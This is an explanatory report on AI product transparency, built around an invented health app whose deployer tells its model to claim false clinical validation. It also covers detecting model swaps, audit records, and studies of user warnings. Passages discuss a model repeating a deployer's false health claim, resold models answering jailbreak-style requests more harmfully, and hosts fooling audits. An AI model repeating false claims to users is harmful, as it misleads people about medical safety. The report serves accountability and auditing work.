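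OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a later update to the Model Spec, on August 18, 2026, that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". How much such a section helps users of other companies' apps depends on its level of authority. Quillwort could override a user-level default with a sentence, but it could not override a root rule.

### An app that calls itself clinically validated

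Suppose Quillwort has never run a clinical trial but adds a line to its system prompt: "Dr Quill is clinically validated. Say so if users ask whether they can trust it." A worried user then asks whether they can trust Dr Quill.

The model can't check whether Quillwort's app is clinically validated because it has no access to Quillwort's files, and there may have been a trial last spring. Either GPT or Claude would probably repeat the claim, and wouldn't be lying in the usual sense because it had no reason to think the claim was false. A more careful answer would be that Quillwort describes the app as clinically validated but that the model hasn't seen the study. The Model Spec recommends this sort of caution when a mistake could harm someone, but only as a guideline, and Quillwort has already instructed its model to sound confident.

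Suppose the deployer is more candid and writes in the prompt, "We haven't run a trial yet, but tell users the app is clinically validated." The prompt now shows that the claim is false. The example of Fred in the October 2025 Model Spec suggests that the model should comply, because the deployer has explicitly overridden the default against lying. But a root rule forbids helping a deployer with illegal conduct, and a false health claim may well be illegal, so a model that applied the rule here should refuse. OpenAI also says that scams and similar violations are hard to prevent through the model's behavior and that it deals with them mainly by other means. The Model Spec gives some support to either response, though the Fred example is closer to this case.

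For Claude, it would matter less whether Quillwort had given the order explicitly. If the constitution's values outrank instructions, the test is whether the order conflicts with those values. The rule about admitting to being an AI doesn't settle this, because people who know they are talking to a machine can still believe a false claim about a trial. Still, if a developer forbids its model to deceive people about what it is, the developer probably wouldn't want it to invent a clinical trial either. Claude would probably keep the name Quill but decline to make the claim.

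A GPT model that claimed the app was clinically validated would still keep its other defaults. On medical questions, it should give information without a definitive diagnosis, and either add that it isn't a professional or suggest seeing one. Quillwort's line doesn't explicitly cancel this, so the same answer might tell a user that the app is clinically validated and that they should ask a doctor. Quillwort could remove the advice to ask a doctor by adding one more sentence to its prompt. But it could not remove the root rule on imminent harm, so if a user had taken too many tablets and felt faint, the model should urge them to get help regardless of the prompt.

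### How closely models follow the rules

All of this describes what the developers want. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to be up to three months ahead of its models, and acknowledges that they don't fully follow it. Training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons. For instance, a model that has learned to avoid false statements about medicines might still make them about the app it runs in.

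*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well its models follow the Spec. The tests cover as many of the Spec's rules as possible with a small number of scenarios. OpenAI concludes that its models have improved broadly over time, and that a small part of the apparent gain comes from judging older models by newer rules. But a good score is only partly reassuring for users, because a model could follow the Spec while deflecting questions as Fred does or keeping a deployer's confidential instructions secret.

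Hidden prompts can also affect users in ways that nobody intended. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether the placement of information about a user changes a model's output. They used six commercial models and 50 descriptions of people, such as "Christian", "union leader" or "physical disability". They put each description in the system prompt or the user's message, or left it out. In one experiment, the models wrote about various groups, and the researchers measured how positive or negative the text was. In another, the models ranked groups for a share of a resource in 40 scenarios.

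All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. In the second experiment, information in the system prompt could also shift the rankings further from those the models produced without it. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is now old, so the size of the effect may have changed. The concern remains because an app that remembers its users might add a line about someone's religion or disability to every prompt. Two people could then ask Dr Quill the same question and get different answers without knowing why.

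The researchers didn't test whether models obey a deployer who wants to mislead users, so their results don't show how often Quillwort's instruction would work. They do cite earlier studies in which models struggled to apply complex constraints, particularly in long conversations, and PIRG's testers saw a similar decline in the talking toys' filters. A rule that protects users could weaken in the same way.

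A direct test would give a model the false line about clinical validation, have simulated users ask about the app, and count how many answers repeated the claim. The test would also need a comparison group without the line, and versions in which the model did and didn't know the claim was false. An average over many prompts would understate the danger to users, for whom the success rate of the best prompt a determined deployer can find is more relevant, because a deployer can keep rewriting its prompt until one version works. If only one wording in ten got the model to make the claim, and Quillwort tried 20 wordings with independent chances, the probability that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Similar wordings would tend to fail together, which would lower that figure, but Quillwort could also learn from each failure, which would raise it.

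### What the model can't see or control

Training a model to be honest has no effect on text the model doesn't write. The model can't correct Quillwort's store page and may never receive information about its claims. According to OpenAI, a model accessed through the API can't determine whether there is a separate end user, or how its answers relate to what that person sees. Quillwort's software could delete the last sentence of every answer, the one recommending a pharmacist, before displaying the answer.

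Deployers can also write messages that appear to come from the model. OpenAI lets them include earlier "assistant" messages that the model never produced. Quillwort could start each chat with a fixed greeting saying that Dr Quill is clinically validated. The user would take this as the model's own statement, and the model would have had no chance to refuse to write it.

Fine-tuning can affect behavior more deeply than a prompt because it changes the model itself. If Quillwort trained its model on thousands of conversations in which Dr Quill never admitted doubt, the model might stop admitting doubt even when nothing in the prompt discouraged it. Hopkins and colleagues found that fine-tuning can undo a fairness property that a developer built in, and it may undo honesty just as easily. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning can at least inspect the training examples. With an open-weight model,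 the deployer can do the fine-tuning on its own computers, without showing the developer the examples.

An honest model could still give users wrong information about itself. Its information about its abilities comes from its training and instructions, and it has no record of its mistakes across other people's conversations. If a user asks how often it gets children's doses wrong, it might invent a percentage as easily as it invents a drug interaction. It also rarely has information about the safeguards around it, such as whether a pharmacist reads its answers. Users can't rely on a model's description of its prompt either, as Neumann and colleagues point out, because some providers instruct their models not to disclose it. For the same reason, finding out which model an app uses requires outside tests as well as a question in the chat.

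A developer could reduce this problem by supplying the facts. OpenAI can already add system messages that outrank the deployer's, and one of these could list a few weaknesses it has measured in the model. OpenAI could update the list on the day it corrected a test result, and every app would get the new version immediately. The list would add a little to the cost of each request and would be irrelevant to many apps, so it might make sense to send it only with questions about health, law or money. It would describe the model rather than the finished app, but it would still give Quillwort's users more information than they get now.

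### Should system prompts be public?

OpenAI compares a system prompt to the manual that a customer-service agent studies before starting work. The agent uses the manual to help customers but doesn't hand it over. Deployers have good reasons to keep their prompts confidential. A competitor could copy a prompt that took months to refine. Someone who knew exactly how a car dealer's chatbot decided on discounts could more easily talk it into a deal that was bad for the dealer. Some prompts also contain dangerous details, because a precise list of what the model must not explain can itself teach a reader something harmful.

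In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its model that only store staff can approve refunds, and that it should use sympathetic language when customers complain. The shop allows the model to reveal the first instruction but not the second. Customers need to know the rule about refunds, but lose very little by not knowing that the sympathy was planned. This suggests that Quillwort could keep its instructions on tone secret, but not an instruction to conceal errors. OpenAI encourages deployers to mark which parts of a prompt the model may share, and leaves the choice to them.

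Neumann and colleagues want audits of AI systems to include the system prompts. Auditors could read the prompts in confidence, which would answer most of the deployers' objections. Auditors would need to see more than one company's text, because the developer, the deployer and other companies can each add instructions without seeing what the others have written. In some supply chains, nobody is in a good position to know all the instructions.

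Publishing prompts would go further, since journalists, competitors and regulators could all read them. Few users would read them, but users might still benefit, because a company would hesitate to publish "we haven't run a trial yet, but tell users the app is clinically validated". Publication would be less effective against a company willing to cheat, which could publish one prompt and run another, or fine-tune the model to follow the instruction without including it in a prompt. Many apps also assemble a new prompt for each user, sometimes with personal information in it, so they could publish only a template.

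A narrower rule might achieve much of the same benefit by requiring deployers to publish only the instructions that affect what the model tells people about itself, the product and its limits. Developers could support this rule by refusing to let deployers mark those instructions as confidential. If a user asked, the model could then say that Quillwort had instructed it to call the app clinically validated, though Quillwort's software could still delete that answer before the user saw it.

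## Can anyone check which model and safeguards a product uses?

A model card helps a user only if the product runs the model that the card describes. Quillwort advertises GPT-6 Astra but mostly uses GPT-5.6 Luna, so a careful user would look up the wrong card. In Italy, the company behind NOVA AI has promised to describe the chatbots it resells, but customers still have to trust the description. Quillwort buys access through a cloud host, which might also swap the model and deceive Quillwort. Several methods can test a claim about which model a product uses, but most suit a programmer with API access better than a person with a phone.

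### How a user identified the model behind Composer 2

Cursor makes an AI tool for programmers, and in March 2026 it launched its own model, Composer 2. Cursor's announcement, *Introducing Composer 2*, calls the model "frontier-level at coding" and credits the improvement to the company's "first continued pretraining run". That phrase implies that Cursor started from an existing model, but the announcement doesn't name that model, which was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

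A developer called Fynn discovered this within hours, VentureBeat reports. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a program that displays each request, and found a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model and soon blocked it again, so the discovery depended on an oversight. The same method wouldn't work on Quillwort if its app sent questions to the company's own server, which then contacted the host, because the user's phone would never receive the model's name.

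Cursor confirmed the connection the same day. Its co-founder Aman Sanger wrote that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog", according to Dataconomy. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, saying it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation" and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under an authorized commercial partnership. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and describes the tests that led the company to choose it.

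Moonshot's license requires a product to "prominently display" the name Kimi K2.5 in its interface if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. A commenter quotes this clause in the forum thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model*. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the requirement at first. Cursor's Lee Robinson said the company was following the license. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, because a commercial agreement can replace the public terms. The clause goes further than the usage rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which don't require a deployer to name the model. But it does more to give Moonshot credit than to protect users, and a small company like Quillwort would be exempt.

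Moonshot has since tightened the terms for its next model. The July 2026 license, quoted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026), requires larger companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the new model commercially. This gives Moonshot some control over hosts, much as OpenAI's approval of intermediaries does.

Cursor's users couldn't have learned how Composer 2 behaves from the base model's name alone. Robinson said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the base and the rest into Cursor's own training, which was why its test results were so different from the base's. A customer would need Kimi's model card to learn which weaknesses Composer 2 might have inherited, and Cursor's own tests to learn which of them remained.

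### How many questions it takes to detect a swap

An auditor with API access can send test questions to a service and compare its pass rate with that of the advertised model. Suppose the advertised model passes 90% of the questions and a cheaper substitute passes 80%. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of accusing an honest service and wants an 80% chance of catching a dishonest one. The number of questions needed is approximately

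n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the pass rate of the advertised model and p₁ is the pass rate of the service if it is cheating. The two constants come from the 5% and 80% targets, and the square roots measure how much each pass rate varies by chance. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the answer is 69.

A dishonest host can make a swap much harder to detect by substituting another model on only some requests. If the claimed model has a pass rate of 90% and the substitute 80%, swapping a tenth of requests gives an overall pass rate of 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%. The auditor then has to detect a gap of one percentage point instead of ten.

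| Share of requests swapped | Pass rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 69 |
| Half | 85% | About 250 |
| A quarter | 87.5% | About 950 |
| A tenth | 89% | About 5,700 |
| A hundredth | 89.9% | About 560,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. These figures assume the auditor already knows the true model's pass rate. If the auditor has to measure that rate with an equal number of questions, detecting even a full swap takes about 157 questions to each service.

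Cost is a smaller obstacle than the table suggests, at least for questions that need only brief answers. In an audit method described below, 250 such requests cost at most about five cents on the models its designers priced, so 5,700 would cost about a dollar. It's harder to send 5,700 questions to a phone app, or to an API without the host noticing. A host that recognizes the test can pass it, however many questions it includes, by answering with the real model and using the substitute for everyone else.

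### Substitutes that are almost the same

The calculation also assumes a clear difference in ability, but a provider can often save money by running a quantized model, a compressed copy that stores its numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested the main detection methods on such copies and on other kinds of substitution. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how often commercial providers cheat.

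They first trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open-weight models from those of their compressed copies. With 10,000 training examples for each version, the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than guessing. Standard tests of ability hardly distinguished the copies from the originals either. On one large test, a version of Meta's Llama scored 78.17% and its compressed copy 77.84%. By the formula above, an auditor would need about 97,000 independent questions to detect that gap reliably. Such a small difference may not matter to most users, but Cai and colleagues warn that compression could also affect a model's safety.

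Another method, model equality testing, tests whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. It needs only text from the suspect service and a trusted one. It had some success with larger models, but when a fifth of the answers came from the compressed copy, it flagged the service about as often as it would have flagged one that made no substitutions.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. The models could usually name their family, but fewer than 5% of their answers about details such as their size were correct. The system prompt "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" usually made other companies' models give the wrong name.

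Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely each word was under the model. These give a much stronger signal than text, but the auditor needs a copy of the genuine model to calculate the expected values, so the method doesn't work for closed models such as GPT and Claude. The values also vary slightly with the hardware and software, and a provider can stop returning them.

### Fingerprints from five simple questions

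A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's answers that distinguishes it from other models. For example, if several models choose a "random" number from a list, each will tend to favor different numbers. Miao, Huang and colleagues built a test on these differences in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). They wrote five questions with fixed options, such as letters, numbers or colors, and recorded 1,000 answers to each from a trusted copy of the model. An auditor then asks the suspect service each question 50 times, for 250 requests in total.

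For each question, the auditor calculates how often each option should appear if both services run the same model, and measures how far the real counts depart from this. The result is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models are the same. The auditor then combines the five p-values:

T = average of tan(π × (0.5 − p)), and combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

This formula lets one revealing question outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions give p = 0.5 and the fifth gives p = 0.0001, the four add nothing to T and the fifth adds about 3,183. After averaging, T is about 637 and the combined p-value is about 0.0005, which is strong evidence of a difference. A simple average of the p-values would be 0.4, and the auditor would miss the difference.

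The researchers tested every pairing of 16 current models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The test distinguished them well, even when both models came from the same company. For the four models they studied most closely, it reached the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. It could also identify the substitute by comparing the answers with stored fingerprints, but only if the substitute was on the auditor's list, since the method picks the closest match from that list.

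Miao and colleagues also simulated hosts that swapped the model for only some requests. With 2,500 requests, the typical error in the estimated share of swapped requests was less than two percentage points, so an auditor could probably detect a host that swapped a tenth of its traffic. This takes fewer requests than the 5,700 in the example because favorite numbers can distinguish two models better than their pass rates do. But the simulated hosts chose which requests to swap at random and never recognized the audit.

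The test's main weakness is that it raises false alarms when the model is genuine but its settings differ. When the researchers changed the style or format of the answers, for instance by requesting lowercase, the same DeepSeek model passed at most 1% of the audits. GPT-6 Sol failed every audit after larger changes, such as adding a persona, which Quillwort's system prompt also does. So an auditor who compared Dr Quill with plain Astra would probably find a mismatch even if Astra answered every question. A fair comparison would require running Quillwort's prompt on a trusted copy of Astra, but Quillwort keeps its prompt secret.

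### What unofficial resellers were selling

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also used fingerprints on real services in *Real Money, Fake Models*, a study of "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT and Gemini to people who can't buy them directly or want a lower price. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. Between September and December 2025, they tested three popular ones that each sold the same eight models, making 24 combinations of service and model.

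Eleven of the 24 failed the fingerprint test because their answers most closely matched a different model. Another three matched the right model but differed substantially from the official version. One reseller charged OpenAI's full price for GPT-5, but its answers looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Price generally didn't predict how well a service performed, so customers couldn't protect themselves by paying more.

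To estimate their method's error rate, the researchers set up six services of their own, three honest and three dishonest. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. With a 3% false-positive rate, the test would wrongly flag fewer than one of 24 honest services on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 failures. The individual matches are less certain. One service sold as GPT-5-mini looked like the larger GPT-5, and two sold as Gemini 2.0 Flash looked like the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reseller might have reasons to make these substitutions, but a test that confuses closely related models could give the same result. The researchers say a match supports a conclusion about which model a service uses but doesn't prove it.

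A model can also pass the fingerprint test and still perform badly. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the genuine model, but they averaged about 37% on questions from a medical licensing exam, while Google's own service scored 83.82%. Zhang and colleagues suspect the resellers had reduced the model's "thinking", the reasoning it does before answering, to save money. If Quillwort bought from such a reseller, it could truthfully name its model and link to the correct card, but the card would still greatly overstate the app's medical ability.

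The developer's safety results might not apply to a resold model either. The researchers sent requests designed to get around the models' safeguards and scored how harmful the answers were. With one technique, the resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave less harmful answers than the original (about 0.67 versus 0.90). With another, one reseller's GPT-5-mini gave more harmful answers than OpenAI's (0.04 versus 0.02).

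These results cover three services that avoid official channels, and conditions may have changed since 2025. They are weak evidence about authorized cloud hosts, which have contracts with the developers and more to lose.

### Tests that a developer gives to hosts

Several companies can host the same open-weight model. Willison notes that when Kimi K3 was released, the routing service OpenRouter was offering it from seven providers. The developer of such a model can publish a test suite to check whether each host runs the model properly.

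Moonshot's first suite checks tool calls, which are a model's requests to other software, for example to search a database. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes how the suite sends a fixed set of prompts to the host and compares the answers with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the hosted model calls tools at the same points and formats the calls correctly. In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the Fireworks-hosted version made 1,703 tool calls, about 13% fewer than the 1,958 made by Moonshot's standard service. All the calls were correctly formatted.

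Anyone with access to the host's API can run a developer's test suite, and the developer knows better than an outsider which faults to look for. Moonshot's newer Kimi Vendor Verifier adds tests of mathematics and of reading text in images, and Moonshot published its own scores for comparison.

A bad result doesn't prove that a host swapped the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to run the genuine Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used program for hosting models. Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error, but the engineer's first attempt was "broken" because of how the software ran the model. The cause would hardly matter to Quillwort's users, since the app would be unreliable either way.

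A dishonest host could still get a good result, because the prompts are public and it could recognize them and answer them with the real model. The suite also tests only the host, so it can't detect a deployer that buys access to one model and advertises another.

Still, hosts have begun to use these suites in their documentation. NVIDIA's card for the Kimi K2.5 it hosts cites the vendor test and gives the settings, including that thinking was on, but it marks several entries about the test data as "Undisclosed".

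### Proof from the hardware

Hardware attestation can help customers check which model a product uses without guessing from its answers. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the owner of the machine can't secretly alter. When the host loads a model there, the hardware calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model or the software around it. The processor signs the hash with a key from its manufacturer. A customer can then check the signature and compare the hash with one that the developer has published.

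This is the strongest of the methods because it can detect a compressed copy that behaves almost exactly like the original. Customers still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and they need software they can inspect and a published hash for the model. The host must also agree to provide the proof, which Cai and colleagues considered the main barrier in 2025.

Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA processor, protection reduced the text it produced per second by about 15% with one request at a time, but by less than 3% with 64 at once. The slowdown for a busy host would be closer to the second figure. The first word of each answer took 9% to 16% longer to appear, a delay of about a hundredth of a second.

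For an app like Quillwort, each answer would need its own signed proof, which independent software on the user's phone could check. Otherwise the company could get an attested answer from Astra whenever an auditor asked and send everyone else's questions to Luna.

Attestation could also cover some safeguards. If Quillwort ran its system prompt and filters inside the protected area, an auditor who had approved them could confirm that the company hadn't changed them since. But attestation, like a developer's logs, couldn't show whether a pharmacist had reviewed an answer.

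### Records that software can compare

An auditor also needs a company's claims about its product in a form that is easy to check. Marketing pages are written for people, and model cards vary too much in content for software to compare them easily. Three newer kinds of record are more structured.

An AI bill of materials lists the components in an AI system. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a Linux Foundation proposal for tracking a system's direct dependencies. Quillwort's list would include its models and its medical database. If the list named Luna and the store page named only Astra, a simple program could find the discrepancy.

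Hong and colleagues' own proposal, the Model Map, traces a model's origins further back. It is a graph of everything known to have influenced the model, including other models, datasets, websites and tests. Each item can have an owner, a date and a link to its documentation. Each connection can have a date, supporting evidence and one of 13 types, such as "training data", "model adaptation" or "output guardrail". A map of Composer 2 would show a "model adaptation" link from Kimi K2.5.

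These connections matter because faults can pass from one model to another. The researchers cite Anthropic's report on Claude 4. An early version of that model was accidentally trained on invented statements from Claude 3 and then repeated them. The researchers mapped 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 connections, some of them nine steps away from the finished model. But a map can include only what somebody has disclosed or discovered. Before Fynn's post, an outsider's map of Composer 2 would have left out Kimi.

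A Policy Card covers what a product may do. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes it as a file that people and software can read and that an AI agent can consult while it works. The table shows how an honest Quillwort might fill in the card's ten sections, and what an auditor could compare with each entry.

| Section | Quillwort's entry (invented) | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Dr Quill chat, version 2.3.0, valid December 1, 2026 to March 1, 2027 | The app's current version and today's date |
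| Scope | Health questions from US adults; GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Luna | Store page: "Powered by GPT-6 Astra" |
| Applicable policies | OpenAI's usage policies of November 20, 2026 | The title "Dr" |
| Controls | If a user asks to change a dose, refer the question to a pharmacist | Chat window: "Ask Dr Quill to adjust your dose" |
| Obligations | Warn users that the model may invent drug interactions | Chat window: no mention of errors |
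| Monitoring | Log every dose question for 90 days; review the log every 30 days | The log itself |
| Performance thresholds | Serious errors in no more than 2% of answers; automatic failure above 3% | Store page: "As reliable as your own doctor" |
| Change management | New tests and approval whenever the model changes | Dates of updates and tests |
| Links to standards | The parts of the EU AI Act and other frameworks that each entry addresses | Any claim of compliance |
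| References | Both models' system cards and Quillwort's own test report | Any claim about ability |

The controls section is the most precise. Each rule has an identifier and specifies the actor, the action, its target and the conditions. The outcome must be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", so software can apply the rule without interpreting written policy. A rule can also list the evidence Quillwort must keep, such as the pharmacist's decision.

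A program could compare the names and dates in this table with the store page every night. It would find the missing model at once and could notify Quillwort, OpenAI or the app store. The comparison with a doctor is harder to check, because someone has to decide whether a 2% rate of serious errors is consistent with it. A language model could flag the sentence for a person to review.

Mavračić has also written a validator, a program that checks whether a card is complete and consistent. It can reject a card that expires before it starts, or one that lets Quillwort delete its logs before the next review. But it would accept a card that falsely named only Astra, because that card would still be complete and consistent.

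Companies already use vendor tests like Moonshot's, but Policy Cards and Model Maps are at an earlier stage. Policy Cards are a proposal with worked examples from finance, health care and defense. The 15 Model Maps are public, but researchers made them, and the framework doesn't require developers to make their own.

### What a signature on a record proves

Quillwort could digitally sign its Policy Card by using a secret key to calculate a code from the file. Anyone with the matching public key could then confirm that the holder of the secret key had signed the file and that nobody had altered it since. The signature would be just as valid if the card named only Astra, because it proves who made the claim but not that the claim is true.

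A signed false claim is still useful to a regulator because Quillwort couldn't blame a marketing employee for misunderstanding the engineers, or a reseller for editing the text. The claim would also be specific, which makes it easier to disprove than a vague line on a store page.

A second signature, from a company with independent evidence, would make the record more credible. OpenAI or the cloud host could sign a monthly statement of how many of Quillwort's requests went to each model, without revealing any conversations. Quillwort could then hide its use of Luna only by buying it through a separate account. The host's signature would be less reliable if the host itself had swapped the model, so an auditor would still need to test the host's answers or get proof from its hardware.

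## Do warnings change what users understand and do?

Few of Quillwort's users would open a Policy Card or a signed statement from its host. They are more likely to learn about the app's faults from an on-screen notice, which can fail at four points. For the notice to work, a parent asking about a child's medicine has to see it and understand that "inaccurate" could mean a dangerous dose. The parent then has to trust the app less where it is weak, without dismissing its correct answers, and check the answer before giving the medicine.

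A warning may not change what users do, even when they have to acknowledge it. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 669 writers had to acknowledge a pop-up before editing an AI-written paragraph, and again before choosing between versions. Some pop-ups warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers who saw no pop-up edited 23.1% of the paragraphs, and none of the warnings reliably changed that rate. Some writers may have clicked without reading, while others may have understood the warning and still preferred the AI's version. People are less likely to ignore a warning about something more serious, such as a wrong dose of medicine.

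### Doubt in the answer itself

A model can express doubt at the start of an answer, where the user is already reading. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this by asking 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began by expressing doubt. Everyone could consult other sources.

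| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The first-person wording significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal wording had smaller effects that could be due to chance. People without the AI did best, as one might expect when the AI was wrong half the time.

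Doubt expressed in the first person also seems to have made people check more. Participants reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the doubtful answers and 23.0% of the others. These self-reports may be unreliable, because participants also claimed to have used the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers, depending on the group, but clicked a link for only 31% to 35%.

The doubt appeared at random, so it also discouraged people from accepting correct answers. When the AI was wrong, first-person doubt raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 percentage points. When the AI was right, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. Suppose that a share p of an app's answers is wrong, and that rejecting a right answer does as much harm as following a wrong one. Adding doubt to every answer then helps only if

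8.4 × p > 3.0 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 26%. At Quillwort's error rate of 2%, the phrase would do slightly more harm than good. If following a wrong answer were 20 times as harmful, though, the break-even point would fall to about 1.8%. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, and the loss of three points may itself be chance. They still suggest that an app should express doubt mainly where it is often wrong or where a mistake would be dangerous.

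The wording of an answer can also affect whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those with "I am sure it's". Quillwort's instruction to sound confident could therefore affect behavior more than any notice around the chat. But *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from a chatbot, found that tone had little effect, because participants generally rated the chatbot as confident however it phrased its advice. A mild hedge before a long, fluent answer may be too subtle to change that impression.

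### A reminder after every answer

Adding the same sentence to every answer is simpler. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) describes a trial, presented in 2025, in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong by design, and then answered again. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". For another group, the researchers highlighted the words the model had been least certain of. A third group had to work out the recommendation from hints.

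For the logic questions, the researchers looked at cases where the advice contradicted a participant's first answer.

| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With the reminder | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With hints only | 58% | 63% |

The reminder was the only change that improved both figures. Bo and colleagues combined them by dividing the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence, because it was the only significant result among 12 such comparisons across the two tasks. The reminder did not significantly improve participants' final scores.

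On the jars, no version improved the ratio, and highlighting reduced justified trust. By the strictest measure, people fully adopted good advice 30% of the time with highlighting and 47% without it. The highlights marked words that were hard for the model to predict. Such words can still be correct, and users can't easily tell which ones are wrong.

These participants had already tried each question themselves, which probably made them more critical than someone who opens an app to get an answer. They also saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring it after seeing it repeatedly, as hospital staff do with frequent false alarms.

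### A fixed notice beside the chat

The simplest notice is a fixed line of text. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested one on 2,610 people, who each discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. A banner stayed above the chat throughout for everyone except the control group.

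One banner, "This chatbot is AI, not human", is roughly what the EU now requires, and it had no detectable effect on any measure. Two others warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when the users were wrong, and one of these added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, about 57% of the control group trusted the chatbot more than a typical participant who saw the warning did.

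Neither of the specific warnings reliably changed how right people felt about the conflict or how willing they were to repair it. So people understood the warning well enough to think less of the chatbot, but still agreed with it that they were right. The trial doesn't rule out a small benefit, because the margins of error for the shorter warning extend just past 0.15 standard deviations on both outcomes, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to look for. Unlike a question about medicine, a quarrel also can't be settled by checking a leaflet or asking a pharmacist.

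*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar result for trust. In an experiment with about 600 people in six groups, a disclaimer did not significantly change trust in AI-generated information, but a fuller warning in advance lowered it. The experiment measured general trust in such information, though, and a user who became equally suspicious of Quillwort's right and wrong answers would be no better at telling them apart.

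No trial compared all three warning positions on the same task, so ranking them involves some guesswork. The evidence that warnings change what people do with medical information is strongest for doubt expressed within the answer and weakest for a general warning beside the chat.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Language models' answers to medical questions now rarely include a warning that the model is not a qualified professional. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) put 500 common medical questions to 17 language models, three times each, and checked the answers for such warnings. The average rate was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for models released in 2023, 7.5% for those from 2024 and 0.97% for those from 2025.

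The trend is less clear than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the researchers ran all the tests in early 2025, so they compared models by release date and didn't observe what users saw each year. They also reported a fall to 1.05% for questions about medical images, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures of 26% to 69% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the type of image. The most relevant finding for Quillwort is that questions about medication safety and drug interactions rarely got a disclaimer in any year, with an average of 2.5%.

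Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, and newer measurements suggest that this advice is now very common. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models. Only 11% of the answers disclaimed medical qualifications, but 85% recommended a professional. When the question came from a patient or caregiver, 95% recommended one.

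These numbers don't continue the earlier series. GPT-3.5 Turbo disclaimed medical expertise in 80.7% of its mental-health answers in the 2025 study, but in 4% to 24% of its answers to Flathers and colleagues, depending on who was asking. Different questions can evidently change the rate more than several years of development. Among current models, 21 included the disclaimer in fewer than 2% of answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus included it in 91%.

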